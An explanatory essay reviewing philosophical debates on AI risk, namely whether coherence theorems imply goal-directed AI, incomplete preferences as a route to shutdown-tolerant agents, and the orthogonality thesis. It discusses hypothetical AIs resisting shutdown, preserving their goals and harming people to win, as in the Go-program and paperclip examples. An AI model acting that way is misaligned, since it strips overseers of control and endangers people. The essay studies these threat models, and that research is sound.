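Richard Ngo examined this restriction in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The restriction gives the argument some content. Suppose the taxi passenger puts a dollar value on being in each city. The first ride makes sense only if San Jose is worth at least $50 more than San Francisco, the second only if Berkeley is worth at least $50 more than San Jose, and the third only if San Francisco is worth at least $50 more than Berkeley. Together, these require San Francisco to be worth at least $150 more than itself. But the same rides can make sense for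 a passenger who can value whole histories, because that passenger may enjoy travelling in a circle.

But no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states, and Ngo pointed out that people often don't. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment can't settle whether they have succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

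The restriction also depends on how much detail a state includes. The taxi passenger never returns to exactly the same state, since they are older and remember the trip. If states include these details, the twitching robot's eight histories end in eight slightly different states, and we can assign a value of 1 to the one that contains traces of the right history.

If states include only the robot's location, and it ends up where it started, then all eight histories lead to the same state. This doesn't help, because the robot is indifferent between them, so anything it does maximizes expected utility. Ngo noticed this problem when he revised the post. We can remove the indifference by assuming that twitching drains the battery and that the robot prefers a full one. Twitching is then a mistake, but only because we have assumed that the robot wants something.

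One commenter proposed a cleverer repair, counting two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes AI systems is likely to favor one over the other. Nobody cares about the exact pattern of a robot's twitches, so a utility function could no longer rank one pattern above another. This blocks Shah's example. Ngo replied that the repair relies on particular facts about which goals to expect, and that once you argue from those facts, the coherence argument doesn't add much.

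He thought it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He later said he was no longer confident in the definitions he had used, though he stood by the post's general argument.

### Simple functions and short programs

Another proposal is to allow only simple utility functions. A function that lists a separate value for every history quickly becomes too large for any machine to store. The robot has eight histories after three steps and about 2 × 10^90 after 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shah agreed that a machine with an explicit utility function inside it would probably be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple. But the twitching robot is a simple machine with no utility function inside it, and the complicated function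 is only our description of its behavior.

Ronny Fernandez used this mismatch in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepted Shah's argument but thought it missed an important connection. On his account, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility. The best way might be the quickest or the one that takes the shortest computer program.

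A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot well. Making it model the whole universe and then work out which twitch leads to the favored history would make it much longer without improving its predictions. A chess program's next move, by contrast, is usually far easier to work out by asking what you would do if you were trying to win than by going through its code on paper.

This explains rather well why the robot doesn't seem to want anything. It also gives a reason to expect instrumental convergence in goal-directed systems, because if we know what a system is trying to achieve but not how it will do so, we predict its behavior by imagining what we would do in its place.

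Shah replied that the test is too broad. Many people without technical expertise can best predict a laptop by supposing that it is pursuing a goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. A commenter answered that a mouse also passes the test without being dangerous, and that the danger increases with the amount of optimization power we must attribute to a system to predict it.

That seems a reasonable answer about laptops, but Fernandez's account has a larger gap. To support the original argument, he has to show that systems more intelligent than us would pass his test. He said he thought most would, but left the reasons for another post. Another commenter noted that the test also doesn't help much with a new design. We would have to work out how the system behaves before we could say which model predicts it best, and by then we could answer the question about danger directly.

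### One history and many choices

Shah did concede to another critic that consistency would rule out some patterns of choice if we also knew what the robot would choose in other situations. The robot lives through only one of its eight histories, but suppose we offered it pairs of them. If it would take the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, no assignment of utilities to the histories would fit its choices.

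The critic added that the theorems imply something substantial about a system once we specify its resources, and that almost everything has limited resources, including a bacterium searching for food. Shah agreed, saying that the necessary assumptions are often easy and obvious for a particular system.

He thought this might change the title of his argument to say that coherence does not imply AI risk, but would not change its substance. To find out what a system would choose, we have to study the system or the process that produced it, and the argument he was attacking assumed only that the system was intelligent. He thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, but he claimed that the case for expecting advanced AI to have goals has to rest on something other than the theorems.

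### Grace's parked cars

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) agreed that a coherent agent could in principle do anything, but she thought people had concluded too much from this. One of her two reasons was that Shah's argument is about logical implication, whereas a forecast depends on probabilities. Coherence may allow every kind of behavior and still make some kinds much more common.

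The other is that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The second is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars are doing the same thing, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles its argument. Similarly, a robot might twitch because it has conflicting urges. If it can notice and resolve the conflict, it will probably stop twitching.

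Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. Some utility function ranks exactly this sequence first. But if the assistant's goal is a good membership and more money for its owner, it now pays $6 for something no better than it had for $5. That gives both the assistant and its makers a reason to change its behavior. Competition from less wasteful systems could have a similar effect.

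Grace then asked what such an agent would become. If it is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, she expects it to settle on a price of about twelve, rather than develop a passion for one particular sequence of trades or an unrelated goal. The new agent would be much like the old one but less wasteful, just as a company wastes less with one chief executive than with three who take turns undoing each other's work. So an agent that becomes more coherent will usually become more goal-directed.

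Grace didn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still give inconsistent answers to the Allais gambles. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary for AI Impacts, where she worked, she wrote that an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can alter its own preferences. The pressure doesn't apply to an entity with no preferences.

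Grace and Shah discussed this and found that they mostly agreed. Grace described how an agent with weak or conflicting goals might come to have strong ones, and Shah accepted that this made sense. He objected to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. He thought it was questionable at best whether GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, cared about anything.

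### Health points

Ngo had a different worry about Grace's reply. He thought the argument needed an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer of expected utility more than it needed probabilities, and that nobody had such an account. Grace had tried to avoid Shah's objection by appealing to preferences inside the agent. But in a footnote, she defined a preference as a tendency to produce actions that favor some outcomes over others. That describes behavior, so Ngo thought Shah's objection still applied.

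Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and you could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people can also die from too much damage, but that doesn't mean they have health points. A doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would do badly, because the concept leaves out cells and metabolism. He thought that people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make the same mistake.

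Another commenter liked the analogy but thought that proving the best way to decide which patients to treat first involved health points would be a great advance, even if nobody could yet define "damage". Ngo agreed that such a result would be useful for setting priorities, and said that economists use utility in much the same way. He objected to using utility to understand how a mind works.

Ngo's point is a serious problem for anyone applying a theorem to a particular machine, but a smaller one for Grace's forecast. We don't need a theory of what preferences are to predict that the unhappy couple will eventually drive off. But we can predict this because we already know that people in cars usually want to go somewhere, and we may not know anything comparable about a new kind of AI.

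### Adding the missing premise

The original argument fails at step 4. Repairing it requires the premise that the AI cares about how the world turns out after it acts, described in roughly the terms people would use, and isn't indifferent between most of those outcomes. Given that premise, coherence makes the AI better at getting the outcomes it wants, because it doesn't waste its resources. Omohundro's 2008 argument already had this premise, because he defined an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them.

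The premise may well be true. Some years later, one defender of the coherence argument replied to Shah that almost any reinforcement learning environment scores a system on later outcomes. Strategies that go in circles score poorly, so training removes them, and it would also remove an overriding preference for histories full of circular trades. In the defender's view, Shah had misunderstood how the argument worked.

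Another commenter thought this was a good reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, but considered it a claim about how people train them, which the defender had tended to assume without stating. The commenter also expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem requires this, and the commenter thought that gave people trying to make AI safe an important opportunity.

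## Do the coherence theorems say what was claimed?

Shah objected only to the last step of the coherence argument, but Thornley thinks it goes wrong earlier. In *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023), he went through the theorems people usually cite and argued that none of them supports the claim that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. An example of a dominated strategy is paying to end up with the slice of pizza you started with.

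He complained that people in AI safety had been citing theorems to support this claim for about fifteen years, although anyone could have found the mistake by looking the theorems up.

### What the theorems assume

The best known is the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It is about preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

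1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when there is only some chance of getting either and it gets the same thing, Z, the rest of the time.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

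The usual answers to the Allais gambles break independence, one of the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The theorem implies that an agent that breaks an axiom isn't an expected-utility maximizer, but it doesn't imply that the agent will ever lose anything. Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form. The main difference is that von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived them from the agent's preferences.

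The Dutch book theorems constrain only beliefs, even though they are stated in terms of losses. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They have spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whatever the weather. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit like this from anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and a related theorem covers people who revise their beliefs in the wrong way. But someone whose beliefs follow all these rules can still have circular preferences, for example about pizza.

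The complete class theorem comes closest to what people wanted. It concerns an agent that doesn't know its circumstances and has a policy for responding to what it observes. The policy is undominated if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. This connects avoidable loss with expected utility, but the proof assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

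In a 2007 paper, Omohundro tried to do without such assumptions and derive expected utility purely from an agent's avoidance of "vulnerabilities". Thornley found that he had left out completeness and continuity. For the part about gambles, Omohundro relied on a 1987 paper by Green, who assumed every axiom except independence and claimed "only a qualified bolstering" of that one.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson made a much more careful attempt in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it could have had, like Yudkowsky's pizza swaps. Gustafsson built one for agents that violate each of the four axioms. But his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so the whole project depends on his case for completeness.

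### The egg and the album

An agent can choose between two options without preferring one or being indifferent between them, so the fact that it chooses doesn't show that its preferences are complete. Thornley tests for indifference by improving one option slightly. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you might still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences.

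No utility function fits these preferences. The album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg with a dollar. Those two would then have equal utility, but you prefer the egg with a dollar.

Thornley took the standard money pump against such an agent from Gustafsson and the philosopher Ruth Chang. In it, A is the egg with a dollar, A-minus is the egg alone, and B is the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and knows that two trades are coming. It swaps A for B, which it doesn't consider worse. Then it swaps B for A-minus for the same reason, which leaves it with the egg but without the dollar it started with.

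Thornley pointed out that the agent's preferences don't force it to make either trade. It can avoid the loss by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once it has given up A, it can't accept A-minus, so it keeps the album. It still has no preference between the album and the egg.

Thornley argued that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can work out in advance what it would do later. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule excludes B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that giving up A could only lead to something worse, so it would have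 kept A.

Gustafsson replies that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. When the agent is offered the egg for the album, A is no longer available and the egg isn't worse than the album, so the agent has no reason to refuse.

Thornley didn't need to settle that question, because he was discussing what an advanced AI will do, not what rationality requires of it. It seems that a machine could easily follow a rule that takes its past choices into account, especially one that saves it money. But it could also avoid the loss by making its preferences complete, and we can't predict from the threat of losing money alone which it will do.

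### What the rule costs

To follow the rule, an agent has to remember what it has turned down. In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader asked whether the agent could get better results by using that memory for something else.

The original wording also failed in cases involving chance. Suppose an agent turns down $50 to keep a ticket with an even chance of winning $200. The ticket loses, and somebody offers $40 for it as a souvenir. Under the original rule, the agent must refuse, because $40 is worse than the $50 it turned down. When a reader raised a problem of this kind, Thornley restricted the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice. The agent can then take the $40, and it ends up with less than $50 only because the ticket lost.

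A more interesting drawback is that the rule makes the agent behave more and more as if its preferences were complete. After it gives up A for the album, it has to act as if it prefers the album to A-minus. Thornley accepted that an agent with a wide enough range of past choices would act as if its preferences had no gaps, but he thought this might take a very long time or never happen.

Another reader argued that the agent's preferences were complete anyway, because decision theory is only about what an agent does. Thornley answered that the coherence argument already has to specify what the agent has preferences about, because otherwise the agent might simply enjoy going in circles, like the taxi passenger. Once we specify this, we can detect a gap in the agent's preferences from its choices. Suppose the agent picks the egg over the album, then agrees to swap the egg for the album, and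 then refuses to swap back for the egg and a dollar, a trade that an agent indifferent between the egg and the album would accept.

Thornley became less sure of his assumption that the agent knows what offers are coming. A reader described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C. It then pays a cent to swap C for B and another cent to swap B for A, so it ends up with A but two cents poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. It would have chosen A at the start if it had known about the later offers.

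Thornley conceded that we may not be entitled to assume such foresight when predicting what advanced AI will do. If we aren't, this pump may give us some reason to expect transitive preferences. It doesn't give us a reason to expect complete preferences, because the agent with the egg and the album has transitive preferences and can still follow his rule.

### A quarrel over a name

Several readers thought the title of Thornley's post was wrong. On a looser definition, a coherence theorem is any result of the form "if you aren't harming yourself in this way, your beliefs or choices are consistent in that way", and there are many of these, including the Dutch book theorems. Thornley didn't object to people using the name however they liked, but he replied that the theorems that are true don't give the coherence argument the premise it needs.

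Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected on the EA Forum and repeated his objection under *There are no coherence theorems*. He compared the post to one titled "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Kenneth Arrow proved that no system for combining ranked votes can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One can question those conditions, and some voting systems fall outside the theorem, but it would be strange to say that there is no such theorem or that everyone who mentions it is wrong.

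Habryka also doubted that the people Thornley quoted believed anything so strong. One can easily imagine an extremely powerful AI that violates the axioms only in some trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley said he had been attacking a weaker claim, that any agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. The agent with the egg and the album is a counterexample to that claim too.

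Habryka found completeness quite reasonable, and he asked for a realistic case of a highly intelligent and economically useful system whose preferences are incomplete. Another reader suggested three. Working out complete preferences might take too much computation, so the system might leave gaps. It might learn to copy human values, which have gaps. Or its makers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, whatever it is offered.

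One commenter tried to supply the missing theorem by arguing that an agent with no preference between two goods would have no grounds to object if the commenter swapped them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule would refuse any swap that left it worse off.

The commenter then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley answered that we can treat a rock as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. He was less successful when the commenter pressed him for a detailed example of a powerful agent with gaps in its preferences. He repeated the abstract case of A, A-minus and B, and said he didn't expect this to satisfy the commenter. That case is enough to refute a claim about every possible agent, but it doesn't show that powerful agents with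 such gaps are likely.

### Committees that make deals

Economists can represent an agent that satisfies the other axioms but not completeness by giving it a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. In *Why Subagents?*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth similarly argued that we can think of a system with incomplete preferences as a committee of expected-utility maximizers, each with a veto. In the case of the egg and the album, one member might value the egg at $100 more than the album, while another values the album at $100 more, so an extra dollar wouldn't change either member's preference.

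Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, disagreed with Wentworth about what this implies. He wrote up their conversation in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth came to think that Soares had a point, and he and David Lorell developed it in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth's earlier model had allowed the members to trade goods but not to make contracts. If they can make contracts, they have a reason to become a single maximizer.

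Suppose, for example, that a two-member committee will receive one of two equally likely offers. One is worth 10 to the first member and −1 to the second, and the other reverses these values. If each member has a veto, the committee will refuse whichever offer arrives. But if they agree beforehand to accept either one, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. The committee then evaluates these offers by the sum of its members' utilities, which is a single utility function, so no preferential gap remains. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences.

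Some readers doubted that the members would always reach a deal. Contracts can be expensive to draw up, and economists have shown that rational traders with private information can't always reach agreements that would benefit them both.

Thornley had a different objection. Commenting on *Why Not Subagents?*, he pointed out that the argument considers only one way for such an agent to make decisions, which he called a "myopic veto rule". Under this rule, the agent refuses any trade for something that one of its utility functions ranks below what it already has. That does lead to avoidable losses. Suppose the agent has the egg and will be offered the album for it, then the egg plus a dollar for the album. It vetoes the first swap and never gets the dollar. But an agent that looks further ahead wouldn't have to refuse the first swap.

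Thornley's own rule doesn't clearly handle this case either, because an agent that keeps the egg at the start hasn't yet turned anything down. Sami Petersen, who had discussed his drafts with both Thornley and Wentworth, tried to do better in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He distinguished three standards:

- An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss.
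- It is invulnerable if it avoids any sequence of actions that will foreseeably leave it worse off.
- It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

Petersen proposed a rule for making a series of decisions, and proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable by following it. He assumed nothing about how many decisions there are or how complicated they are. He took this to answer Wentworth and Lorell, because an agent that can't predictably do better by its own standards has no reason to commit itself to anything else.

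Philosophers were already familiar with the idea that a rational agent could have gaps in its preferences. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, had argued that rationality doesn't require complete or even transitive preferences, only that the agent avoid cycles that include at least one strict preference. He showed that, under the choice rule he favored, an agent that meets this condition always has at least one acceptable option, while one that violates it sometimes has none.

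Petersen asked whether incomplete preferences could help with the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AI that will let people switch it off. Thornley hoped to do this by leaving a gap in the AI's preferences between outcomes where someone presses the shutdown button and outcomes where nobody does, so that it wouldn't spend resources influencing whether the button is pressed. This works only if the gap persists through the AI's later choices.

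One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* doubted that it would. As the commenter understood Petersen's rule, the agent somehow picks between the two kinds of outcome when someone turns it on, then acts as if its preferences were complete. On this reading, Petersen's rule immediately removes the effects of a gap, whereas Thornley's does so gradually.

This objection matters more for the shutdown problem than for the mathematics. In the committee example, an agent that chooses a whole plan at the start would also do better to accept both offers than to refuse both, and it wouldn't need a contract to do so. It would then behave much like the single maximizer that Wentworth and Lorell predicted. But it could still have gaps in its preferences, and it wouldn't have to fill them the same way next time.

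### What follows if preferences are complete

Shah had objected to Thornley's title as well, but after a long exchange they agreed on a statement that does follow from known theorems. If an agent has complete preferences and doesn't follow dominated strategies, we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. The original claim differed only in leaving out the completeness condition.

No theorem shows that an advanced AI will satisfy that condition. Whether it does depends on how people build and train it, and there are plausible considerations on both sides. Some of Thornley's readers thought that expected-utility maximizers were a simple and natural kind of agent, so a search for powerful systems would probably find something close to one.

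On the other hand, closing gaps well takes effort, and an agent that closes them carelessly can make itself easier to exploit. Suppose it decides that it prefers the album to the egg with a dollar, and separately that it prefers the egg to the album. Its preferences are now circular, because it already prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg. Anyone can pump money out of it, which nobody could do while it had the gap and followed Thornley's rule.

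The philosopher Adam Bales concluded in "Will AI avoid exploitation?" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) that the coherence argument fails. He thought the way it fails can still teach us something about how to model advanced AI.

Wentworth and Lorell had meanwhile published a theorem of their own in a 2024 post, "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem". They consider a system that moves between states, where each action has a predictable result and only the final state has any value. Suppose the system could move from any state to any other but always stays where it is. This policy maximizes the value of the final state from every starting point only in the trivial case where all the states are equally valuable.

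This answers the claim that coherence can never rule out any behavior. Shah's twitching robot is an exception only because its utility function is defined over whole histories rather than final states. But the theorem assumes that the system assigns a number to each final state, which makes its preferences complete. A system that didn't rank any state against another could also stay where it is forever without passing up anything it preferred.

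## The orthogonality thesis: what it says and what follows from it

Even if an advanced AI maximizes expected utility, we can't infer from the coherence theorems which outcomes it will value. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, we can't infer this from its intelligence either, because more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Many critics of the classical arguments accept the thesis, as Garfinkel did. They disagree with defenders mainly about what follows from it, and the disagreement is confusing because people use "orthogonality thesis" for several different claims.

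### Four claims with one name

One critic on the EA Forum complained that people defend a weak version of the thesis when someone challenges them, then go back to relying on a much stronger one. It helps to separate four versions:

- No known law: we know of no proof or physical law that ties an agent's goals to its intelligence.
- Possibility: there is no such law, so almost any combination of goal and intelligence could exist.
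- Buildability: people could build highly intelligent machines with almost any goal.
- Independence: among the machines people actually build, knowing how intelligent one is will tell you nothing about its goals.

The claim that we know of no law tying intelligence to goals is so weak that it hardly needs an argument. The stronger claim, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, does need one, because there might be a law we haven't found. The critic pointed out that the law relating mass to gravity would have seemed wildly improbable to anyone who guessed it long before its discovery.

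The name encourages the independence reading, since "orthogonal" can mean "uncorrelated" in statistics. In an informal poll by the critic, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply that intelligence and final goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. When the critic worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and some people may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no logical implication".

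The independence of intelligence and goals would not by itself make AI dangerous. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, illustrate the thesis with chess computers, which vary widely in ability but all have the same goal. You can't infer a chess computer's goal from how well it plays, but you can still predict that it will try to win. If every AI that people build has the goals its makers intended, goals and intelligence will be independent in the same way.

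The argument for catastrophe needs a substantial chance that a very capable AI will have a goal that is bad for people. None of the four versions of the thesis establishes this. People often add that only a tiny part of the enormous range of possible goals is safe, but inferring which goals are probable from which are possible requires a separate argument.

### What the classical texts defend

Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which minds are possible. His abstract describes intelligence and goals as "orthogonal axes" along which minds can "freely vary", which sounds like a claim that the two are independent, but he added "with some caveats". One of his arguments is that humans are loyal to their groups and resent free-riders because they belong to a social species, whereas an artificial mind need not care about such things.

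The EA Forum critic thought this argument could support either side. Every intelligent creature we know of evolved on Earth, so we may have a very biased idea of what intelligent creatures want. But perhaps only evolution, or something very like it, can produce intelligence, in which case artificial minds might have similar motives.

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong argued that the orthogonality thesis holds for AIs that people could build. He first argued that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. He then argued that if people can build human-level AI, they can give it an extremely broad range of goals, and he extended this claim to any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. He wrote mainly for philosophers who assume that a clever enough AI would work out the right morality, and he wanted them to argue for that assumption.

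Armstrong's paper is quite effective against that assumption, but it argues against an extreme view, that every superintelligence designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. That view could be false even if most superintelligences ended up with similar goals.

Yudkowsky distinguished a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form, as he put it in *Orthogonality Thesis*, is that "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given goal and a high level of intelligence. The strong form is that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

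He argues for both by imagining that an alien offers us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and a machine could do the same reasoning because it wanted paperclips, without being twisted or inefficient. Some goals are impossible for anyone, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but making paperclips isn't one of them.

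Yudkowsky said explicitly that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply anything about which AI a researcher would want to build. He drew two fairly modest conclusions from it: people can build a nice AI, and if they try and fail, the AI won't automatically decide to be nice.

Yudkowsky combined orthogonality with instrumental convergence and rapid gains in capability to argue that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. A reader on the EA Forum objected that these premises show only that an AI will not necessarily have good goals. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky immediately added that there were further reasons to expect the problem to be hard.

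Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky did not argue for independence in these texts, though later writers have sometimes credited Bostrom with something close to it. For example, a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues comparing spending on AI safety with spending on emergency food supplies cited him for the claim that a superintelligence's goals are "essentially arbitrary".

### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

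Müller and Cannon thought the problem with the standard argument for existential risk lay in the word "intelligence". They reconstructed the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They thought both premises were true on a charitable reading, but only because the two were about different kinds of intelligence.

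Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. General intelligence is the broader human kind, which they took to include the ability to reflect on one's goals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI would escape human control only if it had general intelligence, because purely instrumental intelligence is confined to a given task.
2. An agent with general intelligence can reflect on its goals and revise them, including for ethical reasons.
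3. The orthogonality thesis is therefore true only of instrumental intelligence.
4. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow. If they are about the same kind, one of them is false.
5. Either way, the standard argument is unsound.

They gave the example of a much-improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The existing program isn't a threat to humanity, since it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances.

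But Müller and Cannon asked why a system that can think of that can't also think that promises are worth keeping, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They thought any line between the two sets of thoughts looked arbitrary.

They also compared the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow orders, while the general keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. This example doesn't help them much, because their general never asks whether she should be trying to win the war. She revises her intermediate goals to serve a final one, and a paperclip maximizer can do that too.

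### Goals and beliefs about ethics

The two philosophers invited criticism on LessWrong, where Müller answered readers under the name VCM. One reader, who believes in objective moral truths, granted that a superintelligence could probably work out most of the ethical claims on their list. But the thesis is about combinations of intelligence and goals, not of intelligence and ethical beliefs. A machine could know that turning people into paperclips is wrong and still do it.

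Müller replied to a similar objection that the thesis, as he and Cannon interpret it, implies that an agent cannot even consider such claims. Another reader answered that an agent can consider any claim without being motivated by it. The reader was right about Bostrom's thesis, which doesn't limit what an agent can think about.

A different reader tried to imagine being in the Go program's position. Suppose you learn that the people around you are unconscious characters in a simulation, and that everyone real is in a secret prison. They will go free if white wins a certain game of Go, and be tortured forever if black wins. You would bribe black's player, avoid being turned off, and get rid of anyone who might help black. You would understand the idea that winning by superior play is more honorable, but it wouldn't change what you did.

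The reader needed this elaborate story because people care about other people, but a machine that cared only about Go could act this way without any false beliefs.

Another objection involved AIXI-tl, a mathematically defined agent that needs far too much computation for anyone to build. It can pursue a reward in a huge range of environments without ever evaluating whether that reward is worth pursuing. Müller replied that the paper had already covered such systems, and the paper does say that they cannot revise their reward functions.

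This is a fair reply to anyone who offers AIXI-tl as an agent that reflects on its goals and keeps them. But AIXI-tl also counts against the first step of Müller and Cannon's argument, because it would have a very broad ability to achieve goals and no ability to reflect on them. A reader asked Müller why an instrumental intelligence couldn't improve itself and seize resources. He said only that it would be "very limited", and that anything general enough to threaten humanity would be too general for orthogonality to hold.

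Bales and colleagues replied by pointing to human history. People have general intelligence, and many have threatened large parts of humanity without the kind of self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe. If this combination is common in humans, it is hard to see why it should be unlikely in machines.

Müller conceded that the standard argument might need only a possibility that AI will escape human control. He also conceded that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and that an agent might need some fixed goal to judge anything at all.

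### Thinking about a goal without giving it up

The mathematician Häggström (2021) focused on that last possibility in his reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and thought it might sometimes do so. But to decide whether another goal would be better, it needs a standard of comparison. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each leads to, and its existing goal will usually lead to more. Omohundro had expected machines to protect their goals for the same reason.

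Häggström allowed for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds, but promises to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximizer will probably agree, because changing its goal is now the best way to get paperclips.

He also offered an explanation for why some thoughts should be inaccessible to the Go program. A more intelligent agent can consider more claims, but it is also better at rejecting false ones, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false when the number of wins stays the same. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the program can recognize that the claim is true without acting on it.

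This reply fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström called this combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubted that it was true but admitted that his argument was slightly circular, because it assumed that an agent can have a stable final goal, and the Tall Order implies that it can't.

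Even the Tall Order might not protect humans. Bostrom considered the possibility that true morality requires maximizing pleasure. An AI that followed such a morality would have a reason to replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter.

Unless the Tall Order is true, it seems clear that an agent could reason about its final goal without wanting to change it. It is much less clear that a real AI will have a final goal that stable. People change their aims partly because those aims conflict and partly because they never knew exactly what they wanted, and a trained machine might change its goals for the same reasons. One LessWrong reader thought unstable goals were probably the default, because it is hard for an agent to keep a goal fixed while improving itself.

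This is a gap in the standard argument, but it doesn't support Müller and Cannon's hope that reflection would make an AI more ethical. Müller said they had assumed only that the results of reflection would not be random. As a reader pointed out, an AI could reason systematically and still conclude that humans are evil.

### Between independence and convergence

Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there might be a middle position, in which reflection leads to one of several possible goals, a smaller set than orthogonality allows. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor defended a different middle position in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024).

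Taylor rejected Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality. She also rejected the view that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases, which she called the Diagonality Thesis and based on the work of the philosopher Nick Land. She argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same, and that increasing an agent's intelligence tends to change its values without making all agents want the same thing.

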